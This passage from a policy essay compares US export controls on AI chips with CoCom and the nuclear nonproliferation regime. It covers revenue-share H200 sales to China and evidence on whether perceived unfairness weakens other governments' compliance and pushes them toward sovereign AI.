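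Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of Reagan's, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and honour their contracts. Reagan lifted it that November. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the ban left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

Europeans were particularly annoyed that the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union throughout the pipeline dispute. Reagan had ended an embargo on those sales in 1981, to the relief of American farmers. His officials answered that the Soviets had to spend foreign currency on grain but would earn it by selling gas. That is a real difference, but it was also a convenient one, because it spared American farmers while European engineering firms lost work. American manufacturers suffered too. Caterpillar lost orders for pipe-laying machines to Komatsu, a Japanese competitor.

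The second big dispute began in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. Investigators discovered that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which went to a Leningrad shipyard. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress later imposed sanctions on both companies.

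Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests until it learned that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. France's excuses were that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well", among others. Congress did not impose comparable sanctions on the French companies. Japanese critics could also suspect a commercial motive, since the US had put heavy tariffs on some Japanese electronics that April. Toshiba's offence was still serious. Other companies' violations made it unfair to single out Toshiba and Kongsberg, but they did not excuse what Toshiba did.

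Neither case shows that Washington generally used CoCom to help its own exporters. Lind and Mastanduno find that the US restricted more goods than its partners and enforced the rules more strictly, so American companies lost sales to European and Japanese ones. The allies had better grounds for accusing Washington of tightening and loosening controls to suit its own foreign policy. President Jimmy Carter, for instance, used them to protest the trial of a Soviet dissident. Businesses called this "light switch" diplomacy because they could not tell which contracts would survive the next crisis.

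### India and the Cray

India was not one of CoCom's targets, but it still had trouble buying an American supercomputer. In the mid-1980s it asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, mainly to forecast the monsoon. Weather simulations need the same kind of computing power as simulations of nuclear explosions. The Pentagon objected because India had an active nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. In 1987, after years of argument, the Commerce Department licensed a single-processor X-MP/14 instead. India could not easily buy a supercomputer elsewhere, because Japan, the only other major maker, coordinated its controls with Washington.

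India's complaint is stronger than any the Soviet Union could have made, because India was a customer rather than an enemy. The American worry was still reasonable, since India had conducted a nuclear test in 1974. Whether the US applied a double standard depends on how it treated similar buyers. Two years later, the next administration had to decide whether to sell supercomputers to Brazil and Israel. Under a rule based on nuclear risk, Israel, with its undeclared arsenal, would have been at least as suspect as India.

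In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre in Pune to build a supercomputer. Its first machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991 and linked many small processors that worked on different parts of a problem at once. Indians celebrated it as a triumph of self-reliance, although the processors were British. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* classes the supercomputer controls as a "fragile bloc", meaning the suppliers controlled the key technology but cooperated too little to keep it from a determined buyer. PARAM made the refusal less harmful to India, but the refusal could still have been unfair.

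### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War ended, whereas the NPT became permanent a year later. Controls aimed at a rival at least have a natural end point when the rivalry is over, although governments may disagree about when that is.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has no named target. Its mandate, as Wolf and Weinstein quote it, is to promote "transparency and greater responsibility" in sales of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It has 42 members, including Russia, South Africa and, since 2017, India. They keep a common list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but each government decides for itself what to sell. Members do not have the veto that each CoCom member had over the others' sales.

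Wassenaar is fairer than CoCom but much weaker. Adding an item to its control list requires consensus, and Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates and used the shared information to gather intelligence. China is neither a member nor an agreed target. Wassenaar was therefore of little use to the US when it wanted to restrict China, so the US worked alone or with a few allies instead.

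### China's charge of containment

Chinese leaders say the US chip controls are part of a policy of containment, the Cold War term for stopping a rival from gaining strength. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the US, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders are accusing Washington of using military danger as a pretext to hold back China's whole economy.

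The Biden administration replied that it was putting a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning that it would strictly control a few technologies with military uses and let other trade continue. Thea Rozman Kendler, a Commerce Department official, described a "scalpel approach" that would reduce China's military capabilities "without unduly interfering with commercial trade".

To judge this reply, it helps to separate three aims that supporters of the controls often mention together.

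| Aim | What it seeks | Rule that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Keep chips out of Chinese weapons and intelligence work | Refuse military buyers and check civilian ones |
| Technological lead | Keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI | Refuse advanced chips to every Chinese buyer |
| Safety | Give the leading developers time to make AI safe | Slow the rivals, and require the leaders to use the time for safety |

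The military aim alone does not easily explain why the controls cover ordinary Chinese companies. Officials answer that China deliberately shares technology between its civilian and military sectors and that its companies must cooperate with the Communist Party. This is a serious reason for distrust, but the same reasoning led the Pentagon to worry about personal computers. Congressman Blaine Luetkemeyer took this reasoning to its conclusion when he said, "We've got to stop everything going to China".

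On the second aim, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the US had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Four years later, an Associated Press report still said the ban on the most advanced chips was meant to keep "an edge" over China in AI. China's charge is therefore partly right. The US is trying to contain China in AI, though not to cut off all its trade. An honest American reply would admit this and argue that China's growing military power justifies it.

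The safety aim depends on American companies using their lead to be more careful, which no chip rule requires. The Cairo Review also casts doubt on whether the controls work well enough to give those companies such a "cushion".

China took its complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, relying on much the same principle of non-discrimination as Czechoslovakia had in 1949. The US answered that national security was not for the organisation to judge. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) suggests that the controls may benefit one country at its neighbours' expense. A security exception is much easier to apply to the controls' military aim than to the wish to stay ahead in an industry.

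### Chips for a share of the revenue

The US government now lets companies sell China some of the chips it used to block, and takes a share of the revenue. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision that summer, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips."

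On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and AMD a comparable chip, in exchange for 25% of the sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In testimony on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, said that Trump first asked for 50%. Huang suggested 15% and accepted 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

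The government collects its share through a tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The January 2026 licensing policy covers chips exported from the United States, but the chips are made abroad. They would presumably enter the US first and incur a 25% import duty before going to China, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. Exporters must also certify several facts about their customers, including who will use the chips remotely from certain countries of concern, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

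The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House committee documents described in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of them were H200s. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

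Far fewer chips have arrived. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was by then the main obstacle. It had told companies in 2025 to stop buying the H20, citing fears of hidden backdoors, and it let in the first H200s only in August 2026, under import licences granted case by case. That month Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). In early December the licensing policy was still in place and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still off limits.

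The payment is hard to reconcile with any of the three aims. Giving the US Treasury 25% does not change how much an H200 would help the Chinese army, and if the chip is harmless, the government had no military reason to withhold it. Supporters of the sales can argue that an older chip keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology without letting them catch up, and that the duty makes their computing power more expensive. That could justify selling the H200, but it hardly explains why the percentage was negotiable. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had lost was worth about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion.

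A government seeking a CoCom exception at least had to argue that the sale was militarily safe and persuade every other member, whereas Washington needed only its own approval to allow H200 sales. The Netherlands and Japan may well see a resemblance to the grain sales of 1982, since American officials have pressed them to restrict their chipmaking equipment while Washington earns money from American chips. Some senators want to force both countries to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

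### A closer precedent than the NPT

The chip controls on China resemble CoCom much more than they resemble the NPT. They restrict civilian goods with military uses, they target a rival without its consent, and their supporters measure success in years of delay. In 1978 the official who had run the Pentagon's export controls estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Takshashila Institution guesses in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* that today's controls have gained the US two to three years in the most advanced chips.

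Supporters of chip controls still borrow the language of nonproliferation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". But the NPT forbids the US to give nuclear weapons to any country, including Britain, and Amodei was not proposing to refuse chips to Britain. His comparison makes sense only if the danger depends mainly on the buyer, which was CoCom's premise.

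A government that defends its AI controls on CoCom's terms, as a way to keep technology from a rival, gives up the NPT's best defences. It can't say that China agreed to the controls or is safer because of them. China also has no treaty duty to help enforce them. Iran breaks its own promise when it hides nuclear material, but a Chinese company that smuggles chips breaks only other countries' laws, and Beijing has little reason to stop it.

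The remaining defence is that no country has to help arm a dangerous rival. This argument is strong and needs neither consent nor an exchange, but it covers only goods that would make a real military difference, and only while the rivalry is dangerous. It is also hard to reconcile with selling the goods for a fee.

The CoCom precedent does even less to justify the burden on countries that are not rivals. CoCom's members could veto one another's decisions, whereas Washington now negotiates with its partners one at a time. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its sales only "under significant duress". Countries outside the alliance have even less say. The Cairo Review cites the philosopher Aaron James's view that trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part, and argues that controls aimed at China can unfairly disadvantage developing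 countries. Malaysian buyers have not threatened the US, but they now need licences because their chips might be diverted to China.

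## Evidence on whether unfairness weakens compliance

An unfair control can still work. A Malaysian company may resent needing a licence that its American competitor does not need, and apply for one anyway. Whether unfairness reduces cooperation is a causal question, separate from the moral question of whether a rule is unfair. The answer depends mainly on what governments believe, since even a fair rule can lose support if enough of them think it is unfair.

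A government that resents a rule could acquire the forbidden technology. It could also obey the rule but refuse stronger inspections or refuse to help enforce the rule against others. Or it could build substitutes so that it no longer needs the suppliers.

### The argument that unfairness erodes the treaty

Some conservative critics of arms control dismiss complaints about the NPT as "a cynical rationalization," in one critic's words, for seeking dangerous weapons. Tannenwald replies that states with no nuclear ambitions regularly make the same complaints. Egypt's delegates, for example, walked out of an NPT meeting in April 2013 because a promised conference on the Middle East had not taken place. This answers the charge of cynicism well, but sincere complaints may still have no effect on compliance.

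Tannenwald therefore also points to the consequences of perceived unfairness. Non-nuclear states that support the treaty have resisted stronger safeguards, tighter rules on withdrawal and plans for multinational fuel production. The nuclear powers have also failed to persuade them to care more about violations by Iran and North Korea. A Brazilian delegate told one preparatory meeting that the test of success was "reducing the basic asymmetry inherent in the NPT". Tannenwald accepts that security and economic interests may explain part of this reluctance, and that the treaty had already survived more than 40 years of complaints.

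In *Zwischen Macht und Gerechtigkeit* ("Between Power and Justice"), the German political scientist Harald Müller (2008) makes a similar case but gives security a larger role, accepting that governments seek nuclear weapons mainly to feel safer. In his view, the promise of disarmament gained time in which many of them gave up their programmes. He expected that if the nuclear powers abandoned the promise, other governments would conclude that nuclear weapons are useful and here to stay, and would slowly but steadily stop defending the rules.

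His main evidence is the 2005 NPT review conference. American officials said that a different administration had made the disarmament promises of 2000, and French officials said they should never have agreed to them. The non-aligned states then blocked every proposal to strengthen the tools against proliferation. They also showed solidarity with Iran, although many were uneasy about its nuclear programme. Security alone does not easily explain this solidarity, since some of them would have been less safe if Iran had got the bomb.

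Müller also predicted that, without disarmament, nobody could permanently stop countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Egypt and South Africa from following India, Pakistan and Israel in building nuclear weapons. In the eighteen years since, none of them has built a bomb, although disarmament has stalled and the crises over North Korea and Iran have both gone badly. A forecast of slow erosion is hard to refute because it has no date, but the evidence so far is against this part of it.

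### Kroenig's test

The opposing view is that governments make these decisions on security grounds and hardly consider fairness. *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2012), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing, includes two versions of this view. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution observed that most of the 30 or so countries able to build a bomb were close American allies that had chosen not to. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, argued that the American arsenal was the best tool against proliferation because it protected countries that might otherwise want their own. If he is right, disarming for the sake of fairness could increase proliferation.

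Müller's count suggests that alliances only partly explain why countries gave up nuclear weapons activity. He lists 26 such countries, whose work ranged from feasibility studies to finished bombs, and counts 16 of them as non-aligned or former Soviet states without an ally's guarantee. American protection may explain why Japan and West Germany gave up such activity, but not why Egypt and Indonesia did.

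Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, put the security view to a statistical test. Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, took the number of US warheads in each year from 1945 to 2011 and looked for a relationship with three kinds of behaviour by other states:

- exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons
- giving sensitive nuclear help to states without the bomb
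- voting on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council

He found no evidence of a relationship with any of them. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) had already noted that little systematic evidence connected nuclear policies with the spread of weapons.

An early draft of the study, reprinted in the hearing record, explains the method. To study the spread of weapons, Kroenig used one entry for each non-nuclear country in each year up to 2000 and estimated how various factors changed the chance that the country would take a step towards the bomb that year. Countries with a military rival or a large industrial base were more likely to do so. The size of the American arsenal, which ranged from six warheads in 1945 to 31,255 in 1967, made no detectable difference. To study Security Council voting, he collected 375 votes by 75 countries on 25 resolutions. NPT members were more likely than non-members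 to vote in favour, but the size of the arsenal again did not matter.

Kroenig reports two exceptions from dozens of tests, and neither supports the fairness argument. American allies were more likely to explore nuclear weapons in years when the US was cutting its arsenal. After 1968, other countries gave sensitive nuclear help less often when the American arsenal was larger. With so many tests, two such results could be due to chance.

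The study is a weak test of fairness mainly because a warhead count measures fairness poorly. The NPT has divided states in the same way since 1970, whatever the number of warheads. The American total peaked in 1967, before the treaty opened for signature, but Tannenwald finds that complaints about double standards grew after the Cold War, when the arsenal was shrinking. Jeffrey Knopf, an American specialist on nonproliferation, writes in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013) that non-nuclear states care less about totals than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons indefinitely, such as the US failure to ratify the test-ban treaty.

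The data also contain less information than their size suggests, because every country faces the same American total in a given year and thousands of entries therefore share only a few dozen values. Anything else that changed over the same years could hide an effect. The Security Council votes are also a weak test, because a resolution usually comes to a vote only after the permanent members have agreed on the text, and a reluctant government may have had it weakened before voting yes.

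Kroenig did not test whether states accept stronger inspections, the area where Tannenwald and Müller expect most of the damage. He concedes that his measures may be too crude and that American policy might affect the mood of diplomatic conferences, but he thinks this mood matters much less than whether more countries get the bomb. His study is fairly good evidence that cutting warheads would not by itself stop a determined government, but it offers much less evidence on whether unfairness makes other governments unwilling to help.

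Knopf distinguishes between a direct effect, in which the nuclear powers' conduct might prompt a state to arm, and an indirect effect, in which it might lead other states to withhold their help in stopping a state from arming. He considers fairness the strongest reason to expect the indirect effect, because people who feel unfairly treated often react emotionally, even against their own interests. But he expects progress on disarmament to bring only a modest improvement.

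Surveys could in principle get closer to people's motives. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* reports that across 27 non-nuclear countries, 36% of respondents supported their own country developing nuclear weapons and 37% opposed it. That is a lot of support for breaking a treaty obligation, but in many non-nuclear countries large numbers of people wrongly thought their country already had nuclear weapons or did not know whether it did. The support could also come from fear of a neighbour or from national pride. A better test would be to remind a random half of the respondents of the nuclear powers' broken promises, then ask everyone whether their country should accept tougher inspections. Survey experiments on nuclear weapons have mostly been about using or banning them.

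### Compliance under pressure

Governments can also comply with a rule they resent because they fear the penalty for breaking it. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions have worked better than they seem to. They failed to stop weapons programmes already under way. But Miller finds that after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, the threat deterred other governments from starting programmes.

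This success is easy to miss because a government that gives up the idea in advance never appears on a list of sanctioned countries. The list contains mostly determined governments that expected sanctions and went ahead anyway, so judging sanctions by those cases alone understates their deterrent effect.

South Korea shows that resentment and compliance can coexist for decades. Almost 40 years after it gave up its French reprocessing plant, it was still complaining about the American restrictions, and a leading Seoul newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". Yet South Korea stayed in the treaty and did not build a bomb. It relied on American troops and trade, so it had a lot to lose. Taiwan, which was similarly dependent, shut down its weapons programme under American pressure in 1988.

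Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject mostly accepted his evidence. In an ISSF roundtable, Julia Macdonald called his emphasis on American sanctions from the mid-1970s onwards "convincing". The effect of the sanctions is still hard to measure, because other things changed at about the same time. Müller credits the NPT, which came into force in 1970, noting that most governments interested in the bomb began their work before the treaty and stopped during the negotiations or afterwards. He and Miller are partly explaining the same decline. The treaty and the sanctions may also have depended on each other, since it is easier to organise sanctions against a government that has broken a promise.

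Even coercion requires keeping promises to those who give in, which is one kind of fairness. If a government stops its programme and the sanctions stay in place, the next government to face sanctions has less reason to stop. Miller (2019) advises making sanctions relief "prompt and meaningful" when a country accepts a bargain.

Iran is the clearest case of a broken bargain reducing compliance. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to them. The US left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. This does not show that resentment was the cause, because Iran had also lost the sanctions relief, and breaking the limits gave it something to trade in later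 talks.

### Refusing stronger inspections

Müller and Tannenwald have better evidence about inspections than about new arsenals. Western governments wanted to make the voluntary additional protocol compulsory for all non-nuclear members of the NPT, but the non-aligned states refused.

In an essay for the Hiroshima Report, Müller compares two disputes over export controls and inspections. Western countries disagreed among themselves in the 1970s and later, and settled their differences through the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the additional protocol. When the West and the non-aligned states disagreed over much the same issues, attempts to tighten the rules stalled. Müller attributes this to their ideas of justice, which were much further apart than those among Western countries. But Western governments also had alliances, similar industries and seats in the suppliers' group, any of which could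 have made agreement easier.

Brazil comes closest to stating the fairness condition openly. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, it ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to hide its enrichment technology from competitors and is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Wider inspections would be inconvenient for both, so Brazil might have refused even if the nuclear powers had disarmed on schedule.

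Other critics of the treaty have accepted the additional protocol anyway. Indonesia brought it into force in 1999 and South Africa in 2002, and more than 130 states have now done so. Believing that the regime is unfair is therefore not enough to make a state refuse. That belief seems to matter most when the state also has something to protect, or a particular grievance such as Egypt's over Israel.

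The timing gives Müller some support. Scheinman (2021) counts the additional protocol, the treaty's permanent extension and stricter supplier rules among the successes of the 1990s, when the US and Russia were cutting their arsenals quickly. Efforts to strengthen the rules further mostly failed after the nuclear powers abandoned the promises they made in 2000. But the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 had also frightened many governments into accepting change, and that fear later faded.

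Governments still enforce the existing rules. In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted by a large majority to report Iran to the Security Council, although resentment may help explain the abstentions.

Pakistan's refusal to negotiate a ban on producing bomb material shows how hard it can be to separate objections to unfairness from security concerns. After India received its waiver from the suppliers' group, a Pakistani delegate called the waiver "discriminatory" and said it would widen the gap between the two countries' stocks of bomb material, harming Pakistan's security. Either reason would have been enough for Pakistan to block the talks.

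### Building substitutes

Countries denied a technology have often built their own version. After India's 1974 test, Canada withdrew from a reactor it was helping to build in Rajasthan. India finished the reactor alone and built most of its later ones to its own designs. It later built its own supercomputer, PARAM, when it could not buy the one it wanted. The US stopped supplying Argentina with enriched uranium in the late 1970s, and in 1983 Argentina revealed that it had secretly built an enrichment plant.

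Practical need is enough to explain these decisions, since a country with a half-built reactor and no supplier has to find another source whether or not it feels insulted. But a grievance can help a government justify the expense. When President Cristina Kirchner announced in 2010 that Argentina would reopen its enrichment plant, she called enrichment "a right that we should never have renounced".

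A substitute weakens the controls because its owner no longer has to accept a supplier's conditions. But it doesn't necessarily lead to a bomb. Argentina kept its enrichment plant, then accepted full inspections and joined the NPT in 1995.

Goswami argues that denial works only when the suppliers control the supply chain, act together and face a buyer that cannot easily adapt. Restricting one critical technology is more likely to succeed than a broad restriction, because a broad one gives the target more reasons to develop alternatives. Excluded countries can also form a rival group, which makes membership of the original group less valuable. Goswami expects the US chip controls to speed up China's drive for self-reliance and to split the world market permanently.

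The nuclear record thus best supports the claim about substitutes, though that claim may have little to do with fairness. There is moderate evidence that unfairness makes states refuse stronger inspections, and very little that it makes them build bombs.

### Responses to the AI controls

Building frontier AI breaks no treaty, but resentment could still weaken the American controls if it led foreign governments to build substitutes or stop helping to prevent smuggling.

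China has gone furthest in developing substitutes, but it started before the controls. It set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The first broad US controls on AI chips came in October 2022, and a third fund followed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or roughly $47 billion. The increase fits Goswami's prediction, but the second fund was also larger than the first, and both came before those controls.

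Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed the sales is more revealing. If a shortage of chips had been China's only concern, it would likely have bought as many as it could. Its officials evidently wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips, or did not trust a supplier that had cut them off before. Relaxing a control may therefore not undo the effects of imposing it.

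Other countries can use Chinese open models instead of American ones without having to build their own. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) argues that open-weight models could replace American ones for many business and government uses in India. India has fewer proven alternatives for advanced cybersecurity, coding and scientific work.

The Anthropic order of June 2026 strengthened the case for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build and run under its own control. But it cannot have caused India's largest programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024. The mission's budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) covers computing power, Indian models, training and support for start-ups. This budget is not much more than some experts expected a single frontier training run to cost by 2027.

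India's programme also still depends on the US. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reports that its computing facility had 38,000 AI chips in early 2026, all from American companies. In February the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a supercomputer in India with the American firm Cerebras. India's rules will govern it and the data will stay in the country, but the chips are American. Such a machine protects India from a foreign company switching off a model, but not from losing future supplies of chips.

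Sarvam, an Indian company with government support, is building models for all 22 of the country's official languages. These models could hardly replace Mythos 5, but they meet a need that American companies had partly neglected, so they would be worth having even if India fully trusted Washington.

The United Arab Emirates reacted to restriction in almost the opposite way from China. After the 2023 chip restrictions, it used less Chinese technology and brought its security standards closer to America's. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and it releases its own open models. Joshi concludes that these efforts have deepened its reliance on Washington. This looks like what Miller found for nuclear sanctions, since a country with a lot to lose complied. China was much more able to make its own chips and had no reason to expect that good behaviour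 would restore its access.

By October 2026 other middle powers had not settled on a common response. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe some governments that want their own models and others that hope to pool resources, adopt AI faster than their competitors or control a part of the supply chain that others need. Many "have yet to make serious moves of any kind". They think the best choice depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" with the US that would give India access to models if it met agreed security conditions. A country that mainly resented American control would be unlikely to ask for more access on American terms.

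### Resentment or fear of dependence

Governments can want their own AI without feeling unfairly treated. Joshi lists security, economic growth and culture among the usual motives, and finds a shared worry about dependence behind them. South Korea had little reason to complain of unfair treatment under the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed it in the top tier, yet in August 2025 it chose five teams to develop national models.

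The June 2026 order is a poor test because it gave foreign governments grounds for both resentment and fear. They could resent it for favouring Americans over everyone else, and fear what it showed, that a model could disappear within hours. A long technical failure at Anthropic would have caused only the fear. If such a failure led to as much new spending on national models as the order did, unfairness probably added little to the order's effect.

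The Diffusion Framework might allow a better comparison. In January 2025 it put Poland and Switzerland in the middle tier and Sweden and the Netherlands in the top one. All four depended on American chips, and most middle-tier countries were unlikely to reach their quotas. If Poland and Switzerland raised their spending on national AI much more than Sweden and the Netherlands did, the insult of a lower tier may have mattered more than the expected shortage. But the framework was short-lived, and Poland has other reasons to spend more on security.

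A clearer test would be cooperation that creates no new dependence, such as an agreement between governments to share reports of serious AI accidents. Sharing them would burden governments little and benefit them all, so a government that feared only dependence would have no reason to refuse. If countries excluded from American models stayed out while similar countries with access joined, resentment would be a more likely explanation than fear of dependence.

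Washington could also find out by publishing its conditions for access to the best models and letting India qualify on the same terms as Japan, while keeping the power to cut off both. India would then be treated equally but would still be dependent. If it lost interest in building its own frontier models, it had probably been reacting to unequal treatment. If it kept building them, it was more likely worried about being cut off.
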